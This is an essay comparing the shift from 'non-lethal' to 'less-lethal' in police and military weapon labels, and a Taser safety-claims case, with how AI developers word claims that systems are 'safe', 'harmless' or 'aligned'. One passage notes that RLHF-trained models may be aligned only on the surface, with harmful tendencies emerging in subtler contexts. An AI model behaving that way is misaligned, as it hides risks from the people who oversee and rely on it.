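# From "non-lethal" to "less-lethal": what a change of weapons label implies for the wording of AI safety claims

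## What do "non-lethal", "less-lethal", "safe", "harmless" and "aligned" each claim?

Less-lethal weapons are those that police use to stop, restrain or disperse people at a lower risk of death than a firearm carries. They include batons, pepper spray, tear gas, stun guns such as the Taser, rubber bullets, water cannon, and devices that dazzle people or emit painfully loud sound. The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2019; final version 2020) gives them two uses, when a situation calls for some force but firing a gun would be unlawful, and as a less dangerous substitute for a gun. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Use of Less-than-Lethal Weapons* (2025) reports that 97.7% of US local, county and state agencies authorise pepper spray, 93.5% stun guns and similar electrical devices, and 91.3% batons.

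Many police organisations stopped calling these weapons "non-lethal" because people die from them. The US military kept the term, with a written definition that allows for deaths. AI developers face a related choice when they describe a system as "safe", "harmless" or "aligned", since AI systems can also do harm. Whether the police's reasons apply to AI depends first on what people claim when they use each word.

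### Risk and safety in Guide 51

Safety engineers have definitions for most of what follows. The standard reference is *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for the committees that draft product standards.

Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. If a launcher fires a rubber round that fractures someone's skull, the fracture is a harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the energy of the round in flight. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on how often people stand in the line of fire, whether a round strikes a head rather than a thigh, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the injury.

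Makers and police forces can lower this risk. Some makers design rounds that flatten on impact instead of penetrating the body. The Portland Police Bureau's directive *1015.00, Less Lethal Weapons and Tools* requires officers in the Oregon city to aim at the legs when closer than seven yards, and below the waist but away from the groin when farther away. The risk that remains after all such measures is the residual risk, and ISO/IEC hold that every product has some because every product includes hazards. They define tolerable risk as the level that a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values, and safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

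A launcher can therefore be safe in the technical sense and still kill people, provided that deaths are rare enough for the society to accept. Two countries could agree on every injury figure and still disagree about whether the launcher is safe. It can also stop being safe without changing, because ISO/IEC say the tolerable level of risk depends partly on cost and on what engineers can achieve, and they ask for a review when new technology makes improvements affordable. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the general public often understands "safe" as protection from all hazards, so they advise standards writers to replace the adjective where they can.

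Writers on AI have adopted much of this vocabulary. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk as the probability and severity of harm from developing, deploying or using AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the structured arguments developers use to justify that a model is safe enough, uses the Guide 51 definitions of hazard and risk directly. It also suggests that what alignment researchers call a "threat model" corresponds to a hazardous event, the Guide's term for an event that can cause harm.

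Of the terms in Guide 51, "harm" fits AI least well. The 2025 report's examples include social disruption, which Guide 51 does not mention. A chatbot's racist answer does not damage property or, in any obvious way, health. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety engineers increasingly count some psychological harm. So, while it is hardly necessary with a rubber bullet, anyone who calls an AI product harmless needs to specify which harms they mean.

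### Four kinds of claim

Suppose police hit 1,000 people with rounds from the launcher and ten of them die (these figures are invented). A spokesperson could describe the launcher in at least four ways.

| Kind of claim | Example | True here? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute: the harm does not happen | "It does not kill." | No | A single death |
| Purpose: what the product is designed to do or avoid | "We designed it to stop people while keeping deaths few." | Yes, if the design work had that aim | Evidence that the designers had other aims |
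| Comparative: less risk than something else | "It is less likely to kill than a rifle." | Yes | A rifle that kills 1% or fewer of the people it hits |
| Measured: how often a named harm occurred under stated conditions | "Ten of the 1,000 people we hit died." | Yes | A recount |

The comparative claim needs a figure for whatever the weapon is compared with. The Congressional Research Service cites a surgeon with the International Committee of the Red Cross who reported that wounds from certain rifles and fragmentation weapons kill only 20–25% of combat casualties. The launcher's 1% is much lower, so a spokesperson could truthfully call it far less deadly than those weapons. It would still fail a standard that an advisory panel to the US military once proposed, under which a non-lethal weapon should kill no more than 0.5% of the people it hits and permanently injure no more than another 0.5%.

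The comparative claim can also hold when the purpose claim fails. The surgeon raised his figure to ask whether such rifles should count as less-lethal weapons too. A rifle that kills a quarter of the people it wounds is less deadly than one that kills half, but nobody designed it to spare life.

Measured claims can mislead when the count is small. If the launcher kills 1% of the people it hits, the chance that 20 people hit by it all survive is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. A small police force could therefore truthfully report no deaths among 20 people hit.

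### Where the five words fall

To an ordinary reader, "non-lethal" is an absolute claim that the weapon does not kill. The United Nations reads it this way and avoids the word because any weapon can have fatal consequences. In official American military usage, the term describes what the weapon is meant to do. The Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013) applies it to weapons designed to incapacitate while minimising deaths and permanent injury, and states that such weapons do not eliminate those risks entirely. A separate Department of Defense instruction adds that they need not have "a zero probability" of killing, so a death that disproves the ordinary claim does not disprove the military one.

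"Less-lethal" is a comparative claim, usually relative to firearms. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, uses the term only for devices with less potential to kill or seriously injure than conventional lethal police weapons "when used as designed and intended". Portland's definition is almost the same. The United Nations also compares with firearms, but its condition is expected or reasonably foreseen use.

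The difference matters when an officer swings a baton at someone's head. That is not the baton's intended use, so under the American definition a death from the blow does not count against the "less-lethal" label. Under the United Nations definition it does, because police managers can foresee such blows. The Portland Police Bureau deals with the problem by classing a strike to the head with a hard object as deadly force, so a single document can treat the same baton as both a less-lethal weapon and deadly force.

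Not every agency uses "less-lethal" as a comparison. The Department of the Interior's definition, one of those the Congressional Research Service collected, is about purpose. It covers devices "designed or intended" for use in a way that is unlikely to kill. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines the word without any comparison, applying it to a weapon or tactic that is neither likely nor meant to kill or badly injure anyone.

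"Safe" and "harmless" both read as absolute claims. A manufacturer who calls a product safe can defend the claim by citing the Guide 51 meaning, which is closest to a comparative claim because it measures risk against a tolerable level. "Harmless" has no such second meaning in Guide 51, so if harm means injury or damage, a harmless product must cause neither.

"Aligned" comes from AI research and describes a system whose goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that definitions differ and some are incompatible. It also says that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, the most advanced models have, so alignment research mostly deals with whether a system behaves as intended.

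Whether "aligned" describes a system's goals or its behaviour, it does not cover outcomes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out that even an agent that wants only to satisfy someone else's desires can act against them, because it holds a false belief or cannot do what it intends. An aligned system can also do harm by succeeding. In their example, a person asks for help with a bomb to use against others, and an assistant that helps this person harms everyone else. They leave open whether developers should align a system with its users, with themselves or with humanity, and a buyer who reads "aligned" on a product page cannot tell which the seller meant.

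*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from safety engineering. Engineers look for hazards in systems that meet their specifications, so meeting the specification cannot be the test of safety. The paper also argues that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. This seems too strong if it means that alignment contributes nothing, since a system that reliably does what a well-meaning operator intends will avoid some accidents. But a system can have either property without the other. For example, a chess program with a badly chosen objective is misaligned but seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

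Of the four kinds of claim, "aligned" is closest to a purpose claim. The difference is that a company can usually know what it designed a product to do, but it can be wrong about whether the finished system in fact has the intended goals.

### "Helpful, honest and harmless"

The best-known use of "harmless" in AI began as shorthand for a research goal. Askell, Bai and their co-authors at Anthropic proposed calling an AI "aligned" if it was helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what they wanted. They described training a model to have these qualities as a goal, and added in brackets, "we are not claiming to have achieved this goal!"

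Askell and colleagues gave "harmless" a fairly narrow meaning. The assistant should not be offensive or discriminatory, should refuse to help with dangerous acts, and should take care when its advice could have serious consequences. In an appendix, they state the criterion in terms of effort: the assistant will always try to avoid harming the people concerned. They also expected what counts as harmful to vary between people and cultures.

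Their experiments measured something narrower still: how often a language model favoured the better of two answers the researchers had written. Scores rose when the researchers placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the question as examples of good conduct. The scores don't measure how often users come to harm.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) then turned the words into a training target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant is trained to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Strictly, the training rewards a prediction of what the raters would prefer. The researchers worried that their techniques might leave models aligned only "on the surface", with harmful tendencies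 that could emerge in subtler contexts.

The title also shows how easily an aim can become a description, even when nobody lies. "Training a harmless assistant" describes an aim, but without the verb, "a harmless assistant" describes a product. The same happened with "non-lethal". According to the Congressional Research Service, the term's defenders hold that non-lethality is the goal of using the weapons, not a guarantee, but the adjective looks the same whether it expresses a hope or a finding. Askell and colleagues say that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment and how far they have attained it. They add that further work might be necessary to keep systems that are not fully aligned from causing too much harm.

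### "AI safety" as the name of a field

"AI safety" usually names a field of research, much as "road safety" names a concern with crashes and implies nothing about whether a given road is safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a project counts as AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By this definition, a researcher who shows that a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a poison is doing AI safety research, even though the chatbot is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise assesses the risks that AI poses and does not certify any product as safe.

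Some authors use "AI safety" to mean a property of products. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it as the property of an AI system to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. A company that calls itself a leader in AI safety could therefore mean that it employs many researchers in the field, or that its products seldom hurt anyone. A list of publications would support the first claim but would be very weak evidence for the second.

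What counts as AI safety is unsettled, and this can affect product claims too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that many researchers in practice reserve "AI safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. A developer who uses the term this way could call a model safe because it gave no help with biological weapons in tests, even though it reveals users' private data.

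## Why did police adopt "less-lethal" while the US military kept "non-lethal"?

The United Nations moved from "non-lethal" to "less-lethal" mainly because the weapons sometimes killed people and the new word was more accurate. American police also feared how juries would react to the old word. The US military never made the change, and when its specialists looked for another term in 2019, they complained that "non-lethal" made their weapons sound unimportant. Anyone who cites the police as a precedent for rewording AI claims therefore needs to know which of these reasons they are relying on.

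### An old definition and a new name

After the riots and student protests of the 1960s, the US government looked for ways to control crowds without shooting at them. In November 1971, about 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss the research this would require, at a conference run by the Security Planning Corporation for the National Science Foundation and the Justice Department. The resulting report, *Nonlethal Weapons for Law Enforcement* (1972), called "non-lethal" "a relative term" in a passage reprinted in Metz (2021), *Brief History of the Evolutions of Counter-Personnel Non-Lethal Weapons*. The report argued that any weapon in regular use will cause some deaths, because bodies differ, devices malfunction and people misuse them. It used "non-lethal" to mean "substantially less lethal", which described weapons designed mainly to avoid a high risk of death or permanent injury, and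 in fact less likely to cause either than a device such as a firearm.

This combines a purpose claim with a comparative claim, and is close to what many police agencies now mean by "less-lethal". Federal advisers had the idea, and nearly the same term, by 1972. They saw no need to change the label, but they complained that "overblown claims" were holding back useful new weapons.

For some years people used the terms interchangeably. In 1973 the US Army Land Warfare Laboratory, working under an agreement with the Justice Department, published a method for evaluating "less-than-lethal (nonlethal, etc.)" weapons. Its analysts proposed estimating two probabilities for each weapon in standard police scenarios, one for the effect the officer wants and one for unwanted effects, such as death. They evaluated the .38 calibre police revolver in the same way to provide a familiar comparison. For blunt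 projectiles, they suggested that an impact of 15 foot-pounds (about 20 joules) was relatively safe, that 30 to 90 foot-pounds would give mixed results, and that anything above 90 would do considerable damage. They warned against pursuing safety alone, since by that test the best weapon might be marshmallows dropped by parachute. They also said that someone would have to set a standard for the tolerable probability of death.

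The label became an issue in June 1986, when Attorney General Edwin Meese brought together 150 police officers, scientists, academics and defence officials. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Tennessee v. Garner* that officers may not use deadly force to seize a fleeing suspect who seems unarmed and non-violent. In that case, Memphis police had shot dead a 15-year-old as he ran from a $10 burglary. The ruling gave police a stronger reason to want another way to stop fleeing suspects.

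The National Institute of Justice's *Report on the Attorney General's Conference on Less Than Lethal Weapons* (1987) explains that the conference chose "less than lethal" over "non-lethal" because any such weapon can kill "if used inappropriately". This reason concerns accuracy, but it is narrower than the one in the 1972 report, which also covered malfunctions and people with weak hearts. Elsewhere the participants took the broader view that any force against a person can kill, so someone must decide how much risk is acceptable. They knew of deaths after Taser use, including the death of a man who had doused himself with gasoline and burned.

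The definition barely changed with the label. In 1972 a nonlethal weapon was one intended not to create a substantial risk of permanent injury or death in normal police use. In 1986 a less-than-lethal weapon was one that officers used to make people comply "without substantial risk of permanent injury or death". The main difference is that the 1986 definition omits "intended". Read strictly, it is more demanding, because a weapon with an unexpectedly high death rate would fail it whatever its designers intended.

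The conference participants also hoped that better weapons would reduce lawsuits and insurance rates. The institute's director, James Stewart, wrote that suits alleging excessive force were causing financial hardship in a growning number of communities. These were reasons to develop the weapons, but the conference gave a different reason for the name.

### The dispute of 1995 to 1997

The argument over names grew heated after a military success. In early 1995 Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni of the US Marine Corps had to protect the last United Nations forces as they withdrew from Somalia. He asked for non-lethal weapons at short notice, and the Marines and the Army supplied what they had, according to the Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office, which manages the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons programme day to day. By late summer, military study groups across the western world were planning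 how to use more of these weapons, and one of the first things they argued about was what to call them.

Much of what follows comes from Sid Heal, who worked on these weapons with both police and soldiers. His essay *The Evolution from "Non-Lethal" to "Less-Lethal"*, from about 2000, describes a fault in each of three labels. Devices called "nonlethal" could kill and sometimes did. "Less-than-lethal" also tended to imply that a device could not kill. "Less lethal" suggested a lethal weapon that worked less well.

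The complaint about "less-than-lethal" is hard to answer because the phrase, taken literally, means much the same as "non-lethal", the term the 1986 conference had been trying to avoid. According to the Congressional Research Service, the police term "less-than-lethal" stresses the contrast with lethal weapons, while the other police term, "less-lethal", stresses the intent behind the weapon. But "less-lethal" contains only a comparison, so it is not obvious how it expresses intent.

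The military groups asked the police for advice because the police had much of the practical experience. Heal writes that law enforcement "universally" rejected "nonlethal" because they felt it would sway juries when an officer killed someone by accident. He does not explain how, but presumably a lawyer for the dead person's family would use the label to argue that the officer had misused the weapon, or that the department had misled its officers about the danger.

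Police remained split between the other two terms. To settle the matter, the National Tactical Officers Association sponsored a study by a group of experts that ran from July 1995 to June 1997. The group chose "less lethal". The part of their definition that Heal gives covers devices used to encourage compliance, overcome resistance or prevent serious injury "without posing a significant potential of causing death". That part limits the risk of death but includes no comparison, even though "less lethal" is a comparative term.

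Heal's "universally" is too strong, because Greg Meyer, a retired Los Angeles police captain, went on calling the weapons "nonlethal". In *Nonlethal or Less-Lethal*, a sponsored column on the website Police1, he asks for a case in which the word caused trouble in front of a jury and reports that none has turned up. This is weak evidence that the fear was groundless, because many lawsuits settle before trial and jurors seldom explain which word influenced them. But it does suggest that police changed the word as a precaution rather than in response to verdicts against them. Manufacturers had legal worries too, and officials later looked into the Taser maker's safety claims.

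Meyer also quotes a letter from California's Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training, which rejected "less-lethal". In 2005 the commission was preparing a training course titled "Less-Lethal Force Options", but a committee unanimously dropped the term and named the weapons by how they work, as "projectile" and "electronic" weapons. The commission argued that the level of force depends on how an officer uses a tool, and that calling a tool "less-lethal" prejudges that level. It also wanted to stay out of disputes over manufacturers' claims. This is probably the most cautious solution anyone tried, since a name like "electronic weapon" includes no claim about risk. Meyer objects that people still need a name for the whole class.

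### The military's definition

Heal points out that nobody can impose a term on American police, so each agency can use whichever it likes. The Department of Defense could end the argument by issuing an order, and on 9 July 1996 it issued Directive 3000.3, *Policy for Non-Lethal Weapons*. The directive defines the weapons by their purpose, and the department still uses that definition with small changes. It covers weapons for incapacitating "personnel or materiel" (people or equipment), so it includes devices for stopping trucks and boats. It also counts unwanted damage to property and the environment among the harms to minimise.

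The directive also states that the chance of death need not be zero. It adds that the weapons, when used properly, should significantly reduce deaths and permanent injuries "as compared with physically destroying the same target". The military is therefore comparing them with something like a bomb or an artillery shell, while the police compare them with a handgun. A weapon that killed one in ten of the people it hit might well pass the military's comparison, but many police managers would hesitate to call it less-lethal.

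The Department of Defense gave no reason in the directive for preferring "non-lethal", but a 1997 Army pamphlet explained that the term expresses intent and that "zero mortality is a goal, not a guarantee". *Nonlethal Policy, Nonlethal Weapons, and Complex Contingencies* (Sheldon, 1999), a Naval War College paper, quotes the pamphlet and concludes that commanders, not non-lethal weapons, save lives. On this view, a weapon is non-lethal because its user is trying not to kill.

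Heal gives two more arguments for defining the weapons by intent. The first is that their effect is hard to measure. An artillery shell has a known killing radius, but a rubber bullet works by breaking someone's will to resist. Some people have fought on after scores of hits, and others have surrendered after a shot that missed. Heal's second argument is that lethal weapons often fail to kill, and nobody calls them mislabelled, so it seems unfair to demand that non-lethal weapons never kill.

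The second argument fails because the two words are not symmetrical. "Lethal" means able to kill, so a rifle that wounds 100 people without killing any of them is still lethal. But a single death is enough to show that a weapon is not "non-lethal". The military can avoid this problem only by giving "non-lethal" a special meaning.

Critics reply that most people will not know the special meaning. The Congressional Research Service reports that they call "non-lethal" a misnomer because many weapons sold under that name have killed or badly injured people. Heal writes that everyone understands that a "nonlethal" weapon can kill. He calls the quarrel "trivial" and says he deliberately used both terms in his essay to show how little it mattered. He would rather police spent the time deciding how to develop and use the weapons. But he also reports that police worried about jurors, who are members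 of the public, and they would have had little reason to worry if everyone understood the word. Heal is more likely to be right about people who handle the weapons for a living.

Others in and around the military were less confident than Heal. Sheldon warned that a few uncritical news reports could give the public unrealistic expectations, and that early successes might raise the weapons' reputation so high that any failure would be catastrophic. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Joint Concept for Non-Lethal Weapons* (1998) told commanders to prepare their troops for questions from the press, but the Marines had a different concern. They worried that opponents or journalists would think troops with non-lethal weapons had given up the option of shooting. They rejected the idea of "non-lethal warfare" and said that civilian deaths would remain unavoidable.

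In its current policy, Directive 3000.03E of 2013, the Department of Defense dropped the comparison with destroying the target. It kept the statement of purpose and the admission that some risk remains. The new version is stricter about evidence, requiring developers to study a weapon's full range of effects on people before troops use it. It also defines a permanent injury as physical damage that restricts a person's work or other activities for life.

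The definitions in the directive's glossary apply "for the purpose of this directive only". This is ordinary drafting, but it shows the limits of fixing a misleading word with a written definition. A reporter who watches soldiers fire non-lethal rounds into a crowd knows the term but probably hasn't read the glossary.

### Seven federal definitions

Police still had no shared definition after adopting "less-lethal". Congress has never defined these weapons in statute. The table below paraphrases the definitions of seven federal bodies, which the Congressional Research Service set out side by side.

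| Federal body | Its term | What puts a weapon in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Justice Statistics | Less-lethal | It gives police an alternative to lethal force |
| Department of Defense | Non-lethal | Its design and main use are to incapacitate while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and damage |
| Department of Homeland Security | Less-lethal | Its design makes it less likely to kill than weapons such as firearms |
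| Department of the Interior | Less-lethal | Its design or intended use is unlikely to kill or seriously injure |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | Less-lethal | It fires "less lethal ammunition" to incapacitate, immobilise or stun |
| Government Accountability Office | Less-lethal | It is neither likely nor intended to kill or seriously injure |
| National Institute of Justice | Less-lethal | Used as designed, it has less potential to kill or seriously injure than conventional lethal police weapons |

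Six of the seven use "less-lethal", but only Homeland Security and the National Institute of Justice compare the risk of death with that of another weapon. The Bureau of Justice Statistics describes what the weapons are for but not how often they kill. The FBI's definition is circular because it relies on the phrase "less lethal ammunition". So "less-lethal" in a federal document does not necessarily mean that anyone has compared the weapon with a gun.

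### "Intermediate force capabilities"

Two decades after Directive 3000.3, Colonel Wendell Leimbach, the head of the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons office, decided that the name was a handicap. "Because we are nonlethal, we are not prioritized", he told an industry conference in June 2019. According to Metz, Leimbach complained that the armed services had not fielded effective weapons his office had developed. He wanted officials and industry to talk about "intermediate force capabilities" instead, meaning options between mere presence and lethal force.

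In May 2020 the Joint Non-Lethal Weapons Directorate became the Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office. DSIAC's *Pentagon's Non-Lethal Weapons Office Pushing Gray-Zone Warfare Tools* notes that the Defense Department was then trying to make its forces more lethal. The office changed its name at that time because "non-lethal" made it harder to ask for money.

Leimbach and LeVine (2020) explain the change in *Winning the Gray Zone*, under the heading "Words Matter". They write that "non-lethal weapons" makes people think of police work, rubber bullets, bean bags and pepper spray, and that for decades the services limited their spending and planning on such weapons to policing and security units. They call the new term more accurate because it covers a wider range of technology, such as long-range dazzling lasers and materials that jam a boat's propeller. They don't suggest that the old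 term hid a risk of death.

It is unclear whether the name was the obstacle. Leimbach and LeVine offer no evidence that the services would have bought more of the same weapons under another name. They also mention other causes that seem at least as important. Few troops outside law enforcement units train with the weapons, and budget planners may see money spent on them as money taken from lethal weapons.

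The new term, "intermediate force", did not replace "non-lethal". Leimbach and LeVine describe it as "non-doctrinal", and it covers non-lethal weapons along with other non-lethal tools. The renamed Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office still runs the "Non-Lethal Weapons Program" and publishes the definition from Directive 3000.03E. The title of LeVine (2022), *Nonlethal Weapons and Intermediate Force*, uses both terms.

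### The United Nations changes its wording

The United Nations took about 30 years to abandon "non-lethal". Its 1990 principles on police use of force called on governments to develop "non-lethal incapacitating weapons", so that officers would rely less on means that can kill or injure. In 2014 the UN Human Rights Council encouraged states to supply their police with "non-lethal weapons". By 2018 the council was using both terms in one sentence, asking for protocols on non-lethal weapons while "bearing in mind that even less-lethal weapons can result in risk to life". The guidance that followed, published in draft in 2019 and finalized in 2020, avoids "non-lethal" on the ground that any weapon can kill.

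No jury or budget seems to have been involved, so this is the clearest case of a change made for accuracy. But the purpose of the documents had also changed. In 1990 the United Nations wanted governments to develop more of these weapons. By 2019 it was also trying to restrain their use. Its guidance records that people have used them for torture and unlawful killing. The United Nations now asks police to report every death or injury that the weapons cause to a judicial or similar authority, and that request would have been awkward if it still called them "non-lethal".

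### Accuracy, liability and standing

The evidence that police feared liability is weaker than the evidence for the other two motives. The 1986 conference and the United Nations both gave accuracy as their reason at the time, and Leimbach and LeVine were just as open about wanting better standing for their weapons within the military. The evidence for the liability motive comes largely from Heal, who was close to the discussions but was summarising the feelings of many people, and from Meyer, who mentions the argument but doubts it.

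Liability helps explain why the police changed their term and the military did not. An American police officer who accidentally kills someone may well have to answer to a local jury. A soldier who does the same abroad is much less likely to face one, so the Pentagon took less of a risk by keeping a word that juries might take literally. The Pentagon's power to impose a definition probably explains the rest. An army can teach every recruit what "non-lethal" means in its manuals, whereas American police had no single manual to define it.

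Among the police themselves, accuracy and liability are harder to tell apart as motives, because "non-lethal" was a legal risk only if jurors would find it false. Either motive would have led a department to drop the word. A department that cared about accuracy would then want to know how often the weapons killed people, while one that cared only about lawsuits could stop after changing the label.

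The police record on that test is mixed. The National Institute of Justice has funded safety research on these weapons since the 1980s, but the Congressional Research Service found in 2025 that the federal government still had relatively little data on how police use them, and that few studies of their health effects existed as a result. The number of separate police agencies may explain this better than indifference does. By contrast, the Department of Defense, which kept the less accurate term "non-lethal", ordered its developers to find out what each weapon does to people before anyone fires it.

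## What changed when Taser's "non-lethal" claim was challenged?

The Pentagon wrote its definition of "non-lethal" for soldiers. In 2005 Taser International, an Arizona company that sold stun guns to police and private citizens, added the definition to its marketing because the state's attorney general thought buyers might misread the word. His office published several of the company's old sentences alongside their replacements, so we can see exactly what wording changes he obtained.

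### The claim and the missing autopsy reports

A Taser fires two darts on wires, and the current between them makes a person's muscles lock up. Its maker began selling the Advanced Taser to police in December 1999. By the end of 2003, more than 4,300 police agencies had Tasers, according to *As Taser warns of more risks, cities bear a burden in court*, a 2017 Reuters special report.

For years company officials said the weapon had never caused "injury or death to another human being". *Stun Gun Fallacy* (Schlosberg, 2005), a survey for the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, reports that one edition of the company's training slides stated that "no deaths have ever been attributed" to the technology and that it had caused no long-term injuries. By then Samuel Powers, an Arizona sheriff's deputy, had sued the company over a vertebra he fractured in 2002 when he volunteered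 to be shocked.

In July 2004 the *Arizona Republic* reported that medical examiners had named the Taser as a cause or contributing factor in three deaths and could not rule it out in two more. The newspaper also found that the company had never had the autopsy reports it cited as proof of safety. Officials admitted they had started collecting the reports only that April, according to the opening of the article, which the website Brownwatch reposted as *Company that markets Taser Guns Made False Claims* (2004).

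The company maintained that the Taser was not to blame in any of the 42 deaths it had reviewed. But most of that analysis relied on press accounts and police statements, according to News On 6's *Medical examiners link Tasers to five deaths* (2004). The chief executive, Rick Smith, answered, "I know in my heart what the truth is." He could reasonably dispute the five deaths that medical examiners had linked to Tasers, since examiners sometimes get a cause wrong. The company's reliance on press accounts and police statements was harder to defend, because it meant the company had not checked its own claim.

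### Two inquiries

The newspaper's series prompted two official inquiries, according to IRE (2004), an association of investigative journalists. The first came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. Taser International's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2005, records that SEC staff told the company in December 2004 they were looking into its statements about safety. When the company announced this in January, its shares fell by more than 14%, according to CBS News' *Feds Probing Stun Gun Claims*. In the same week, the office of Arizona's attorney general, Terry Goddard, said it was also examining the safety claims.

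The SEC inquiry became a formal investigation in June 2005. In December Taser International (2005) announced that the SEC's staff had finished investigating the company's medical safety statements and would not recommend enforcement "at the present time". CFO reported that the rest of the investigation, into trading in the company's shares, also ended without action in 2006. Neither outcome means that the SEC found the safety claims to be true.

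Goddard's inquiry never became a full investigation. On 22 December 2005 the Arizona Attorney General's Office (2005) announced that the company had agreed to change its website and other marketing materials, and described the changes as voluntary. That word understates the pressure on the company, which was facing two inquiries and a series of shareholder lawsuits. But Goddard did not order anything, impose a penalty or rule that the old sentences were false. The shareholders, who said the company had misled them about safety, eventually settled for nearly $22 million, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

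### The old wording and the new

Goddard's office published the first, second and fourth changes below. The third comes from DeFalco's *TASER changes marketing language to appease Ariz. regulators*, an Associated Press report from earlier in 2005.

| Before | After | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| "How can it be so effective yet non-injurious?" | "How can it be so effective and yet minimize the risk of injury?" | Absolute to purpose |
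| Designed to incapacitate "without causing death or permanent injury" | Designed to incapacitate "while minimizing the risk of death or serious injury" | Purpose, with a more modest aim |
| "leave no lasting after effects" | "are more effective and safer than other use-of-force options" | Absolute to comparative |
| "non-lethal" | "non-lethal", with a footnote to the Defense Department's definition | Absolute, as most readers would take it, to purpose |

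The second sentence was already a purpose claim, strictly speaking, because the company was describing a design, but many buyers would have heard a promise. Unlike the other changes, the third arguably made the claim bolder. Police choose between Tasers, batons, pepper spray and their bare hands, so checking whether Tasers are "safer than other use-of-force options" would require injury rates for all of them.

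None of the new phrases gives a rate of injury or death. Someone considering the top consumer model, at $995.95, could now learn that it might injure or even kill, but not whether it did so once in a hundred uses or once in a million, because "minimizing the risk" fits both. The phrases also leave out who was in most danger and whether it mattered where the darts landed. The company did add an 18-point product warning, which gave careful buyers more information than the slogans.

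In April 2005, the International Association of Chiefs of Police concluded that independent data on deaths in custody did not yet exist, so it would have been hard to state a death rate that year. But Taser did have counts. Its slides referred to 50,000 volunteers and more than 3,600 documented uses by police. From these it estimated "well over" 17,000 police uses, assuming it heard about only 30% of them, although 3,600 divided by 0.3 is 12,000. Taser could have published the counts alongside the deaths it knew of, or said that nobody yet knew the rate.

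The footnote was an odd remedy, because Goddard had objected that the company's use of "non-lethal" did not match the dictionary, and the footnote left the word in place and gave it another meaning. Goddard's office quoted the military's definition but stopped just before its comparison with weapons that destroy their targets, so readers of the statement could not see how undemanding that comparison was. Schlosberg had complained a few months earlier that the company was using the military term to make its product sound safer than its competitors' "less-lethal" weapons.

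The company also soon changed its wording to "less-lethal", in the mid-2000s according to Reuters, although it still described its products as "non-lethal" in its March 2006 annual report. Not all police adopted the new term. In August 2011 Richard Haas, a University of Cincinnati police officer and certified Taser instructor, used a Taser on an 18-year-old student, Everette Howard, who then died. The coroner could not determine the cause of death. Haas later told Reuters that the Taser was classified as "non-lethal".

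One reason may be that old training material stays in use. Of the 56 California agencies with Tasers in Schlosberg's survey, only 13 were using the company's latest slides, and two still had a version from 2002. Even in the latest slides, the company repeated in four places that Tasers had caused no long-term injuries, though it had added a small-print warning that people might be hurt or killed.

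### From "no effect" on the heart to "avoid the chest"

The Arizona agreement concerned advertising, but the company was still making absolute claims about the heart in the training material that taught officers how to use the weapon. According to one instructor's note, the "heart rate does not change at all" in a test with the darts across the chest, in the "worst case" position. The slides showed officers aiming at the centre of the chest.

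In June 2005 the company warned police that repeated or prolonged shocks might impair breathing. In response, Louis Graham, the police chief of DeKalb County in Georgia, put away the 125 Tasers he had bought the year before. The warning did not mention cardiac arrest. Shortly afterwards the company received a study it had paid for, which showed that a Taser's pulses can "capture" the heartbeat, making the heart follow the pulses. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a disordered rhythm that stops the heart from pumping properly. A second study in 2006 found the same danger in animals when the darts landed near the chest, but not when they landed elsewhere, such as the abdomen. Both studies suggested that police should avoid aiming at the chest, but the company did not tell them this until the autumn of 2009.

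Taser International's new advice, in *New Medical Research Disproves the Acidosis Theory of Liability*, was to aim at the back, or at the lower torso from the front. The company called the cardiac risk "extremely low". The Associated Press' *Taser issues advisory on use of stun guns* (2009) reported that this was the first time the company had suggested any risk of cardiac arrest. Company officials denied suggesting one, and said the bulletin did not state that Tasers can cause cardiac arrest.

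The company said in the bulletin that aiming lower would make the weapon work better and avoid "the remote potential risk of cardiac effect". Three days later, in the memo *TASER Training Bulletin 15.0 Regarding Medical Research Update and Revised Warnings* (2009), it told police that the change had "less to do with safety" than with protecting them from lawsuits. Smith told police officials on a conference call that chest hits were "definitively" not dangerous, and told Police Magazine that he would take one himself "all day long". An officer who heard all this could easily have concluded that the company had changed the aiming point for legal reasons.

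Citing a field study, the company also put the risk of serious injury from a Taser at 0.25%, or one use in 400, in the memo. This was the closest its warnings came that year to a measured claim. The company said the risk to the heart was "much lower" but gave no figure.

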